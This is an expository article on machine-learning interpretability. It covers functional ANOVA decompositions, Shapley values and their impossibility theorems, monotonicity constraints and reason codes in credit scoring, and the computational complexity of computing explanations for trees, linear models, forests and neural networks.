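
Statisticians measure interaction by splitting a function into a constant, an effect for each input, an effect for each pair, and so on:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

The method is called functional ANOVA, after the analysis of variance. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding, who worked it out for independent inputs. The constant is the average output over all cases. The effect of an input at a given value is the average output among cases with that value, minus the constant. The effect of a pair is the average output among cases with both values, minus the constant and the two single-input effects. The effects of larger groups are calculated the same way, so each term contains only what the terms for smaller groups leave unexplained.

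If the four cases of the agency function are equally likely, the average output is 0.5. When the first agency reports a default, the possible outputs are 1 and 0, which also average 0.5, so the effect of that report alone is zero. Every other single-input effect is also zero, so the interaction between the two inputs accounts for all of the output's variation around 0.5.

| First agency | Second agency | Output | Constant | Single-input effects | Pair effect |
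|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | -0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | -0.5 |

If we average over the second agency's reports, the term $-2x_1x_2$ becomes $-x_1$ and cancels the $x_1$ term in the formula. So $x_1$ has no effect of its own on average, even though its coefficient is 1.

Any function of a finite list of inputs can be split in this way, including a deep network or a forest. As with deep boosted trees, the problem is the number of terms, since 20 inputs give 190 pairs and 1,048,576 terms in total. An additive model keeps only the constant and the single-input effects. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (2025) describes a common extension, GA²M, that adds the pairs. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, points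 out that people can plot every term with one or two inputs, so a black box would be readable if its terms with three or more inputs were negligible.

### The same function in different populations

The size of each term depends on the cases as well as the function. Suppose each agency reports a default for one applicant in ten, independently of the other. The average output falls to 0.18. When the first agency reports a default, the second doesn't nine times out of ten, so the output averages 0.9 and the report has an effect of +0.72 relative to the overall average.

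*InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that when inputs are independent, the variance of the output divides exactly among the terms. Here the single-input effects account for 78% of the variance and the interaction between the two inputs for 22%. When the four cases were equally likely, the figures for the same function were 0% and 100%.

If the two agencies never both report a default, the interaction disappears, because $x_1 + x_2$ gives the right output in the remaining three cases. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three cases to show that a pair effect can be redundant. It also considers two inputs that are always equal, in which case a model could be using either one and its predictions on real cases would not reveal which. When some combinations of inputs never occur, a function can have several valid decompositions,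 and the researchers choose the simplest.

### Shapley values for two agencies

Shapley values combine all these terms into one number per input. When the inputs are independent, an input's Shapley value is the sum of its single-input effect, half of every pair effect it belongs to, a third of every three-way effect it belongs to, and so on.

If the four cases are equally likely and only the first agency reports a default, the pair effect is +0.5, and each input gets half of it, +0.25. Revealing the inputs one at a time and averaging over both orders gives the same result. When the first report is revealed first, the expected output stays at 0.5, and the second report then raises it to 1. In the other order, the first report produces the whole increase, so each input averages +0.25. If both agencies report a default, the pair effect is -0.5 and each input gets -0.25.

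The same report, $x_1 = 1$, therefore counts for the outcome in one case and against it in the other. A clerk who saw two values of +0.25 would not learn that the agencies disagreed, which is the whole reason for the output. Both values are +0.25 whenever the output is 1 and -0.25 whenever it is 0, so a clerk who already knew the output would learn nothing from them.

The other two kinds of explanation do better here. The sufficient reason for any output is both reports together, and the smallest change that alters the output is a change to either report alone. From these, the clerk can see that the output depends on how the two reports compare. The function is also easy to put into words, but it becomes hard to explain when each input must be given a separate effect.

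The same holds for much larger interactions. For example, a function might take reports from 20 agencies, each with a 50% chance of reporting a default, and output 1 when an odd number of them do. All the variation in its output comes from a single term that involves all 20 inputs. Nobody could plot that term, and every Shapley value is +0.025 or -0.025, yet the phrase "an odd number of reports" describes the function completely. As with the vote of 21 trees, the difficulty with a trained model is that nobody provides such a description.

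### The impossibility theorems

Attributions can also mislead when inputs don't interact. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. It is linear if the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the attributions for each. Shapley values meet both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the case in question.

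The theorems show that for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, any complete and linear attribution method can fail to improve on random guessing when people use it to infer how a model behaves. This applies to inferring how small changes to the input affect a prediction, detecting whether a model relies on a spurious input, and recourse, which means advising people how to get a different decision.

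Two invented banks that score applicants on income alone show how this can happen. Both give -0.5 to an applicant with an income of 3 and +0.5 to the average applicant, whose income is 5. Any complete method must then give income an attribution of -1 at both banks, because income is the only input that can account for the difference in scores. At the first bank, the score rises in a straight line between the two incomes. At the second, it stays at -0.5 until income reaches 4.5 and then climbs steeply. A raise to 4.2 would get the applicant a loan at the first bank, with a score of 0.1, but not at the second. The attribution depends only on the scores at incomes of 3 and 5, so the applicant cannot use it to work out how large a raise is needed.

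If the applicant knew that both banks used straight lines, an attribution of -1 over a gap of 2 would give the slope, and the advice would be easy. This is why the theorems do not apply to linear models. They also do not apply to questions about infinitesimal changes, which require only the slope at the applicant's own position.

The theorems show what can happen for some models in a class, but they don't establish how often it happens in the models people train. Either way, Bilodeau and colleagues give sound practical advice. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly, which can work better than many complicated attribution methods. For example, the applicant could ask each bank to score an income of 4.2.

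### Replies to the theorems

Günther and colleagues ask what a person must know about a model for an explanation to be useful. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone doesn't rule out. Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and even for additive models that use such a tree for each input. They become informative if the depth of the trees is limited. Slopes are also uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but they are informative for functions whose slopes are limited in size and can't change too fast.

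Additive models are readable to a regulator who has the graphs, because the graphs show the whole function. The result for additive models is consistent with this, since it concerns a person who has only one number per input, for one applicant, and doesn't know how jagged the curves might be.

An explanation that comes with a guarantee does better. Günther and colleagues examine anchors, which are rules that cover a range of cases, such as "income below 3.5 and at least two missed payments", along with how often the model gives the same answer in those cases. A rule that always holds is close to a sufficient reason, and it is informative even for trees of unlimited depth. A rule that holds 99% of the time is not informative for such trees, because a deep enough tree could still produce any pattern of predictions on a finite sample. This suggests that the definition of "informative" is too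 strict to measure usefulness, since a loan officer would learn a good deal from such a rule.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is broader than Bilodeau and colleagues found, but also easier to fix. It proves that attribution to single inputs fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that attribution to groups can succeed. For the two agencies, a group attribution would give the whole +0.5 to the pair of reports, so the clerk would at least know to look at them together.

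Analysts often discard an input if the average size of its Shapley values over many cases is close to zero, but this can remove an input that affects the output. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs an example in which the data lie on a ring and the first input has a Shapley value of zero at every point on it, although the output clearly depends on that input. This is possible because the calculation also evaluates the function at combinations of inputs off the ring, where its values can cancel the effect. If each column of the data is shuffled separately before the Shapley values are computed, the average covers those combinations too, and a small average does justify discarding the input.

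When developers retrain a model with strongly correlated inputs, the new model may perform equally well but rely most on a different one of those inputs. A ranking that is faithful to each model would then have to change, so it would not be stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order. Averaging the attributions of many models gives a stable result, but it leaves the correlated inputs tied.

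Some practitioners think critics of explanation methods ask too much. The newsletter post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on these methods until researchers have defined exactly what they measure. It accepts most of the criticisms, but mainly as guidance for research. This position is reasonable for an analyst who is looking for bugs and can check each suspicion against the model, but less so for a refused applicant, who usually gets one explanation and has no chance to check it.

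### How much interaction trained models contain

If trained models contained little interaction, much of this would matter less. Researchers measure it by how much of the variance in a model's predictions the smaller terms can reproduce. In their paper on categorical inputs, Ferrere and colleagues report these shares for single-input effects alone:

| Task | Model | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
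| Classifying mushrooms | Classifier with 22 inputs | About 100% |
| Recognizing a handwritten 3 | Neural network | 54% |
| Connect-4 positions | Random forest | 45% |
| Results of Dota 2 matches | Deep neural network | 36% |
| Poker hands | Transformer | 0.3% |

Poker is a real example of the pattern in the hypothetical case of the two agencies. The value of a king depends on whether the hand contains another king, so single cards have almost no effect on their own. For the handwritten digits, adding combinations of neighboring pixels raised the share to 86% but required 10,000 terms.

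The mushroom figure needs some caution because the data contain only 8,124 mushrooms, while about 10^14 combinations of inputs are possible. A sum of single-input effects may match a model on those mushrooms but differ considerably from it on combinations nobody has observed. The agency function also looked additive when one of its four cases was missing.

Models trained on tables of numbers seem to contain less interaction. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere and colleagues examined boosted trees and neural networks trained on six well-known datasets. For census data on income, the effects of single inputs reproduced 91% of the variance in the boosted trees' predictions and 94% in the network's. For data on superconductors, with 81 inputs, the figures were 86% and 89%. The share was at least 85% for every model, including the effects of pairs of inputs where the study used them.

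Interaction does not account for even the whole of the missing part. The researchers applied the same method to models built with no terms beyond pairs, which a perfect method would have reproduced completely. On California house prices, it recovered only 89% of one such model, compared with 86% of the boosted trees, so most of the shortfall for the boosted trees could be error in the estimate.

Bénard's algorithm, which is made specifically for trees, leaves much less unexplained. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports that with this algorithm, single-input and pair effects accounted for all but about 1% of the variance of boosted-tree models. However, Ferrere and colleagues note that the algorithm can handle only shallow trees, which already limit how many inputs can interact.

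The doctoral thesis *Partial Responses* (Walters, 2025) rewrote neural networks and other black boxes as sums of curves for single inputs and effects of pairs of inputs. Some of the resulting graphs are simple. On artificial data in which the outcome depended on whether exactly one of two conditions held, the method recovered only a single pair effect. On diabetes data, several of the curves from a neural network were straight lines. A model of deaths in intensive care needed a pair effect for patients with both low blood pressure and a low consciousness score, which a doctor could read from one chart.

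*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that adding just four well-chosen interactions to additive models helped narrow the accuracy gap between them and black-box models on a set of prediction tasks.

These shares are averages over many cases, but an applicant wants an explanation of their own. When each agency reports a default for one applicant in ten, the constant and the single-input effects reproduce 78% of the variance. For the one applicant in a hundred for whom both agencies report a default, they add up to 1.62, but the true output is 0.

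## Non-monotonic functions

In the agency function, a report of a default can raise or lower the output, depending on the other agency's report. In the loan formula, more income never lowers the score, and another missed payment never raises it. A function is monotonic if each input can move the output in only one direction, and lenders rely on this property when they explain refusals to applicants.

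### One input and all inputs

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, give the definition for one input. A function is non-decreasing in input i if, for any two values a ≤ b of that input and any values of the others,

$$f(x_1, \dots, a, \dots, x_n) \le f(x_1, \dots, b, \dots, x_n)$$

A function is non-increasing in an input if raising that input, with the other inputs held fixed, never raises the output. It is monotonic in that input if it is either non-increasing or non-decreasing. The output of a monotonic function can stay level over a range of input values, as it does between the steps of a decision tree, but it cannot change direction.

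The agency function is non-monotonic because a monotonic function must move in the same direction for any values of the other inputs. With the second report fixed, the output moves only one way as the first report changes, but that direction depends on the second report. A function can therefore be non-monotonic even if its output never reverses direction when one input changes and the others stay fixed.

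*Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter property. A classifier is fully monotonic if raising any number of inputs at once never lowers the prediction. This requires the possible predictions to have an order, such as refusal below approval. Inputs that lower the score can meet the condition if their scale is reversed. For example, the invented bank's formula would be fully monotonic if it counted 6 minus the number of missed payments.

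In the loan formula, a higher score always means a higher probability of repayment and never turns an approval into a refusal. So if the score is monotonic, the probability and the decision are too.

### The scale of 2017

In *Ideas on interpreting machine learning*, Hall, Ambati and Phan (2017) rank functions by how hard they are to explain. All three worked at H2O.ai, which sells machine learning software, and wrote partly for banks and insurers.

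| Type of function | What holds for an input everywhere | Hall's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and monotonic | Direction and size of its effect | Easily interpretable |
| Non-linear and monotonic | Direction only | Interpretable |
| Non-linear and non-monotonic | Neither | Difficult to interpret |

The ratings come from Fast Forward Labs' question-and-answer page *Interpretability in conversation with Patrick Hall and Sameer Singh* (2017), where Hall calls the scale a "simple heuristic". Most machine learning algorithms produce functions of the third type.

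Hall and colleagues emphasize direction because of reason codes, the short statements that lenders generate automatically to explain a refusal. "Your savings balance was too low" makes sense only if a higher balance would have helped, or at least not hurt. If the score rises with savings to a point and then falls, the lender has to check which side of that point the applicant is on. If the direction also depends on other inputs, the lender has to check those too.

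Hall and colleagues recommend ranking the reasons with the max-points-lost method, which compares the applicant with the ideal customer. At the invented bank, the ideal customer has an income of 10, no missed payments and twenty years with the bank. The refused applicant has an income of 3, two missed payments and five years with the bank. This applicant loses 5.6 points on income, 1.0 on missed payments and 0.3 on years, so income is the first reason.

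Income comes first, or ties for first, among the reasons for every refusal by this bank, because anyone below the threshold is so far from an income of 100,000 that they can't lose more points on anything else. The applicant at (4, 4, 5) has an exactly average income and four missed payments, but would still read that income was the main problem. Measured against the average applicant, this person loses nothing on income and 1.5 points on missed payments. Monotonicity ensures that each reason is right about direction, but the order of the reasons still depends on the baseline.

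Hall and colleagues also say that, under a monotonic model, nobody who got a loan could have less in savings than somebody who was denied one. That is true only if the two people have the same values for every other input. Under the loan formula, someone at (3, 0, 5) gets a loan, while someone at (3.5, 2, 5), who earns more, is refused.

Under the US lending rules in force in 2026, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and these must accurately describe the factors it scored. But according to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, the lender need not say how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason. A lender with a non-monotonic model can therefore comply without saying whether the applicant's residence was too long or too short, so the applicant won't learn whether to stay put or move.

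### Two runs per input

Sufficient reasons also take little computation to find when a model is monotonic. In 2021, Marques-Silva and colleagues proved that, for any fully monotonic classifier, a tester can find one by running the model twice per input feature, without seeing how it works inside. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) traces the result for yes-or-no features to a 2005 paper by Goldsmith and colleagues; the 2021 proof also covers numerical features.

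Their example is a classifier that predicts a student's grade from four marks between 0 and 10:

$$S = \max(0.3 \times \text{quiz} + 0.6 \times \text{exam} + 0.1 \times \text{homework},\; \text{project})$$

The project is optional, and a student who skips it gets 0 for it. A score of at least 9 earns an A, 7 a B, 5 a C, 4 a D and 2 an E, and anything lower is an F. One student has 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and no project, which gives a score of 9.5 and an A. Which of these marks guarantee the A?

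The method keeps two copies of the student, a low one and a high one, which both start with the real marks. It takes the inputs one at a time, sets the input to 0 in the low copy and to 10 in the high copy, and runs the classifier on both. If both grades are the same, the input stays free and the copies keep their extreme values. If the grades differ, the method restores the input's real value in both copies and adds the input to the reason.

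| Input tested | Low copy | Grade | High copy | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | (0, 10, 5, 0) | C | (10, 10, 5, 0) | A | Keep |
| Exam | (10, 0, 5, 0) | E | (10, 10, 5, 0) | A | Keep |
| Homework | (10, 10, 0, 0) | A | (10, 10, 10, 0) | A | Free |
| Project | (10, 10, 0, 0) | A | (10, 10, 10, 10) | A | Free |

After eight runs, the tester knows that 10 in the quiz and 10 in the exam guarantee an A. Every student with those two marks scores at least as high as the last low copy and no higher than the last high copy in each component. Because the classifier is monotonic, the student's grade must lie between the two copies' grades, which are both A. Running the classifier on every combination of whole-number marks would take 14,641 runs and would still not cover half marks.

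The reason is irreducible because letting either of the two marks vary could change the grade. An irreducible reason need not be the shortest one. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a function that outputs 1 if the first input is 1 or if the second and third both are. When all three inputs are 1, the second and third together are an irreducible reason, but the first alone is a shorter one.

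The same thing happens to a student who also has 10 for the project. If the tester takes the inputs in the order above, the quiz, exam and homework all become free, and the project mark alone is the reason. If the tester starts with the project, that mark becomes free, and the method returns the quiz and the exam. Both answers are correct. Marques-Silva and colleagues show that listing all the reasons can be far harder than finding one, even for monotonic classifiers.

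The method can be reversed to find a set of inputs that could be changed to alter the prediction. The reversed method starts with every input free and tries fixing each in turn, keeping it fixed only if the two copies still get different grades. For the original student, it returns only the exam, again after eight runs. Every input in the resulting set is needed, though a different set might contain fewer inputs.

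Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their program with Anchor, a widely used tool that looks for anchors, the rules that cover a range of cases. On a bankruptcy dataset, their program ran the classifier 24 times on average and Anchor ran it 1,217 times. On a diabetes dataset, the averages were 16 and 2,967. Anchor's rules were also less reliable. In 64.1% of the bankruptcy cases and 18.8% of the diabetes cases, some possible inputs fitted the rule but got a different prediction. The program's exact reasons, which are guaranteed to have no such exceptions, were on average no longer than Anchor's rules for bankruptcy and almost the same length for diabetes.

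### When both ends agree

The proof relies on the fact that if a monotonic function has the same output at both ends of a range, it has that output everywhere in between. Without monotonicity, the output can change within the range even when the ends match. For example, the support vector machine trained on three loans accepts applicants with 0 or 20 years at the bank but refuses those with 2.

Blood pressure gives a fuller example, because both very low and very high values can be dangerous. Suppose an invented hospital flags patients whose score is above zero:

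$$\text{score} = -3 + 0.04 \times \text{age} + 0.001 \times (\text{pressure} - 120)^2$$

Age runs from 20 to 90 and pressure from 60 to 180. A patient aged 50 with a pressure of 170 scores 1.5, and the hospital flags them. The two-run method first sets this patient's pressure to 60 in one copy and 180 in the other. Both copies score 2.6, so the method frees pressure. It then sets age to 20 in one copy and 90 in the other. These copies score 1.4 and 4.2, so it frees age as well. The method ends with an empty reason, which would mean that the hospital flags everybody, but the same patient with a pressure of 120 would score -1 and would not be flagged.

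A tester cannot detect the error from the runs alone. They have to know that the classifier is monotonic from another source, usually from how its developers built it.

An analyst who has the pressure curve can easily repair the method. The curve is U-shaped, with its lowest point at 120, so the test should use 120 instead of an endpoint of the range. At 120 the score falls below zero, so pressure has to stay fixed. With pressure fixed at 170, even a patient aged 20 scores 0.3, so age is free and the pressure of 170 is a sufficient reason on its own.

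This model belongs at the bottom of the 2017 scale because it is neither linear nor monotonic, yet one graph shows the full effect of blood pressure. A doctor can see that 170 is too high and 70 too low, and can give each patient a reason that states the right direction. The model is additive, so the curve is the same for patients of every age, and this makes it readable. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, 2026) reports a similar advantage for additive neural networks, which sum a separate small network for each input. Guaranteed minimal reasons are intractable to compute for neural networks in general but easier for additive ones. Refaeli's algorithms keep much of that advantage when the network allows limited interactions between inputs.

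### Direction without size

Functions at the other extreme are monotonic but have many interacting inputs. The grade classifier is a mild example. A better project mark never lowers a grade, but how much it helps depends on the other three marks. Raising the project mark from 0 to 9 doesn't change the grade of the student with 10 in the quiz and exam, but it takes a student with zeros everywhere else from an F to an A.

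Monotonicity fixes the sign of an attribution. If increasing an input never lowers the score, and an applicant's value for that input is above the baseline, each switch from the baseline value to the applicant's value in the Shapley calculation raises the score or leaves it unchanged. The attribution is the average of these changes, so it cannot be negative. The agency function lacks this guarantee, so the sign of a report's attribution could change from case to case.

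An applicant who knows that a model is monotonic knows that a raise can't hurt, but doesn't know how large a raise they need. The two banks that scored applicants on income alone both used monotonic models, yet the same raise was enough at only one of them.

The number of possible functions grows quickly with the number of inputs. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 yes-or-no functions of six yes-or-no inputs, and 7,828,354 remain even if a yes answer can never count against anyone. A single prediction can also have many irreducible reasons. In the vote of 21 one-question trees, an applicant who answers yes to everything has 352,716 of them, one for each set of 11 answers. The two-run method finds one in 42 runs, which is useful to this applicant, but a regulator can learn little from it about how the model treats others.

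The scale therefore puts some models in the wrong order. A boosted model with 500 deep trees can be monotonic in every input, so it ranks above the blood pressure formula, even though the formula is far easier to read. Non-monotonicity explains one part of the difficulty. When a function is non-monotonic, an input's effect no longer has the same direction for everyone, so reason codes need further checking and the two-run method no longer works. The size of an input's effect stops being fixed once the function is non-linear, and interactions make this worse, whether or not the function is monotonic.

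### Building in a direction

Developers can force a model to be monotonic in chosen inputs. In a boosted tree model, the training algorithm rejects any split on income that would give higher earners a lower average prediction. Later splits on other inputs can still break monotonicity. Suppose a split at an income of 3 gives average predicted repayment rates of 40% below and 60% above. Further splits might then produce a leaf of 65% on the low side and one of 45% on the high side, and some applicants' predictions would fall by 20 percentage points if they earned more. The algorithm therefore also sets a limit, say 50%, that no leaf on the low side may exceed and no leaf on the high side may fall below. Each tree's output then never falls as income rises, so the sum of the trees never falls either.

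The simplest way to make a neural network monotonic is to allow no negative weights and to use an activation function that never decreases. Increasing an input then never lowers the output of any layer. The network for the two agencies does not meet these conditions because it has a weight of -2. It could not meet them and still do its task, because no monotonic function can detect disagreement.

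Sartor and colleagues explain that this simple method is too restrictive with the most common activation function, which turns negative totals into zero. Such a network can only produce convex functions, whose slopes stay the same or get steeper as an input rises, so it could not learn that the first year with the bank counts for more than the tenth. Older designs avoided this problem by using activation functions that level off at both ends, but these make training harder and limit how high or low the output can go.

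Sartor and colleagues prove that two other designs work. The first alternates the usual activation function with its mirror image, which turns positive totals into zero, so curves can flatten as well as steepen. With three hidden layers, such a network can match any non-decreasing function at any finite set of points. The second keeps the usual activation function and makes every weight zero or negative. Each layer reverses the direction of its inputs, and over four layers the reversals cancel out.

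Some developers instead add a penalty during training whenever the output moves the wrong way. This is easier, but they usually apply the penalty only to the training cases, so the output may still move the wrong way elsewhere. The penalty is therefore not enough to justify the two-run method, which sets inputs to extreme values that may be far from any training case.

### The cost in accuracy

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much predictive performance credit models lose under these constraints. Koklev trained boosted trees with and without the constraints on five public datasets, using three software libraries (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), and compared their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. As a check, Koklev also trained XGBoost models with every constraint reversed,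 so that a higher income, for instance, could only increase the predicted risk. The table gives the relative loss of AUC with the correct and reversed constraints. The first loss is an average over the three libraries.

| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs constrained | Loss, right direction | Loss, wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
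| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | About 3.7% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 2.5% |

The largest loss for a single library with the right directions was 2.9%, on the Polish data. On the German data, CatBoost did slightly better with the constraints than without, though with 300 test cases the difference could be chance. The large losses in the last column show that the constraints restrict the models, and Koklev takes them as evidence that the chosen directions were right.

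AUC measures only how well a model ranks people. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, got about 13% worse on the Polish data. A bank that uses the probabilities to set interest rates or reserves would notice this change more than the loss in ranking accuracy.

The small losses in predictive performance are also partly due to Koklev's choice of which inputs to constrain. He constrained only those with a clear economic direction, checked the directions against the training data and left the doubtful ones free. The result is good evidence that sensible constraints reduce performance only slightly, but not that a fully monotonic model would perform nearly as well. None of the five models is fully monotonic, so the theorem of Marques-Silva and colleagues doesn't apply to any of them as a whole. A tester could still hold the unconstrained inputs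 at the applicant's values and run the method on the rest. For a LendingClub applicant, that would test three inputs and keep the other five in the reason whether they mattered or not.

Koklev's graphs suggest that some non-monotonicity in ordinary models is an accident of training. In the unconstrained model of Taiwanese credit cards, the predicted risk dipped at some points as payment delays grew longer, and in the LendingClub model it fluctuated as credit scores rose. The constraints removed these irregularities. Hall and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a batch of training data happens to contain many people with large savings who defaulted. A regulator may reject a model that learned to penalize savings from this batch, even if it fits the data.

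### When the truth turns back

A monotonicity constraint can remove a real pattern as easily as a false one. Koklev gives the example of age, whose relation to default is often U-shaped, and advises leaving such inputs unconstrained unless the data support a single direction.

The blood pressure curve shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the hospital has equal numbers of patients at five pressures and requires that risk never fall as pressure rises. The best-fitting curve, by squared error, is then level up to 140:

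| Pressure | True contribution to the log-odds | Best non-decreasing fit |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 120 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 140 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 160 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

For a patient with a pressure of 80, the constrained model understates the odds by a factor of about 2.7. It also gives the simple but misleading explanation that this patient's pressure adds no more to the risk than a pressure of 120 would. The explanation describes the model correctly, but the patient's pressure does add more risk.

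A developer who knows where the curve turns can replace the input and avoid choosing between accuracy and a fixed direction. Risk in this example rises steadily with the distance from 120, so a model that uses the distance is monotonic in it, and "too far from 120" is a valid reason code. For the two agency reports, the developer needs a new input that combines them, such as whether the agencies disagree. Both replacements require knowing the pattern before training, and people often use black-box models because they don't know the pattern.

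## How hard it is to compute an explanation

For a fully monotonic classifier, a computer can find a sufficient reason by running the model twice per input. Most black-box models allow no such shortcut, and trying every case soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. A model with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 1.3 × 10^30 possible cases, which would take a computer about 40 trillion years to check at a billion cases a second. In 2020, Barceló and colleagues proposed defining interpretability by this difficulty. Under their definition, for example, decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks for a given question if answering it is a fundamentally easier computational problem for trees.

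### Complexity classes

"Easier" here refers to how fast the number of steps grows as models get larger. Computer scientists sort problems into classes on that basis:

- Polynomial time contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.
- NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every yes has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, as when someone shows that three changes would reverse a refusal by naming the changes.
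- coNP contains the questions for which every no has such a proof, as when one successful applicant with the same income and missed payments proves that those two inputs do not guarantee a refusal.
- #P contains the matching counting problems, such as how many of the possible applicants with a given income would get the loan.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that the complete problems of NP, coNP and #P have no polynomial-time algorithm.

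Deciding whether a prediction has a sufficient reason with at most three inputs can be harder still, because even checking three proposed inputs may be a coNP problem. Questions about whether such a reason exists belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe is larger than both NP and coNP.

### Single models and ensembles

Barceló and colleagues compared decision trees, linear models and neural networks, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) added ensembles whose members vote, with or without weights, such as random forests and boosted trees. The table combines both sets of results.

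| Question about one prediction | One tree | One linear model | Ensemble of either | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most k inputs alter it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
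| With some inputs fixed, how many cases get a yes? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| What are the Shapley values? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-hard | #P-hard |

(A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in #P but may lie outside the class.)

To check a sufficient reason in a single tree, a computer looks at every leaf that a case with the fixed values could reach and sees whether they all give the same output. In a linear model, it sets each free input to the value that most favors the opposite decision, as with the loan formula, and sees whether the decision changes. Neither method works for an ensemble of trees, because the trees share inputs and a value that moves one tree toward the opposite decision may move another away from it. The computer therefore cannot choose the input values one at a time or check each tree separately.

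Some explanations are easier to compute for linear models, and others for trees. The shortest sufficient reason is easy to find in a linear model, because a computer can rank the inputs by how strongly they support the decision and fix them from the top until the decision is certain. No such ranking works in a tree, because how much fixing one input helps depends on which others are fixed. Counting cases is easier in a tree, because every case ends in exactly one leaf and a computer can add up the counts from each leaf.

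The attributions for the loan formula took only one multiplication each, but they divided up the score. Shapley values are hard to compute for the decision, which is 1 if the score is above zero and 0 otherwise. Bassan and colleagues also average over possible values of the other inputs instead of using one baseline applicant, so the computer has to calculate what share of possible applicants would get a loan when certain inputs are fixed. For an applicant with an income of 3, that share was 36 of 147 combinations. Listing combinations works with two free inputs but not with a hundred. For linear regression, whose output is the score itself, Shapley values remain easy to compute.

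Even when the output is a decision, a single linear model is hard to explain only if its coefficients have many digits. The loan formula's coefficients are 40, -25 and 1 in units of 0.02, so whole-number inputs give fewer than 600 possible scores. A computer can take the inputs one at a time and record how many combinations lead to each score. Bassan and colleagues prove that a method of this kind computes the Shapley values of any single linear model with small whole-number coefficients, but that computing them for ensembles of such models remains #P-hard. Barceló and colleagues report that a computer can quickly approximate the count to any desired accuracy for a linear model but, under standard assumptions, not for neural networks.

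### Turning a formula into a forest

Bassan and colleagues give a short proof that forests are hard to explain, adapted from a 2021 proof by Izza and Marques-Silva. Their proof shows that a fast way to check sufficient reasons for forests would also solve the well-known logic problem of deciding whether a formula made of clauses joined by "or" is true in every possible case.

A formula about loan applicants might have three clauses: the applicant has a job and owns a home, has no job but has a guarantor, or does not own a home. Each clause becomes a small tree that votes to grant the loan when the clause is true. Two more trees always vote to grant it.

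| Tree | Votes to grant the loan if the applicant |
|---|---|
| A | has a job and owns a home |
| B | has no job but has a guarantor |
| C | does not own a home |
| D | applies |
| E | applies |

The forest needs three votes out of five to approve a loan. Trees D and E always vote yes, so the bank grants the loan if at least one clause is true and refuses it otherwise. The majority vote therefore gives the same answer as the formula. The construction works for any number of clauses. With k clause trees and k - 1 trees that always vote yes, there are 2k - 1 trees and a majority is k votes, so one true clause is enough.

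This forest accepts an employed homeowner. The empty set is a sufficient reason for that prediction exactly when no change to the inputs could alter it, which means the formula is always true. It is not, because an unemployed homeowner without a guarantor satisfies no clause. Adding a fourth clause for exactly those applicants would make the formula true in all eight possible cases, and the resulting forest of seven trees would accept everyone.

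With three yes-or-no facts about each applicant, a formula can be checked by going through all eight cases. With 100 facts and several hundred clauses, no known method is fast for every formula, and the general problem is coNP-complete. Checking sufficient reasons for forests must be at least as hard, because a fast way to do it would also give a fast way to check every such formula.

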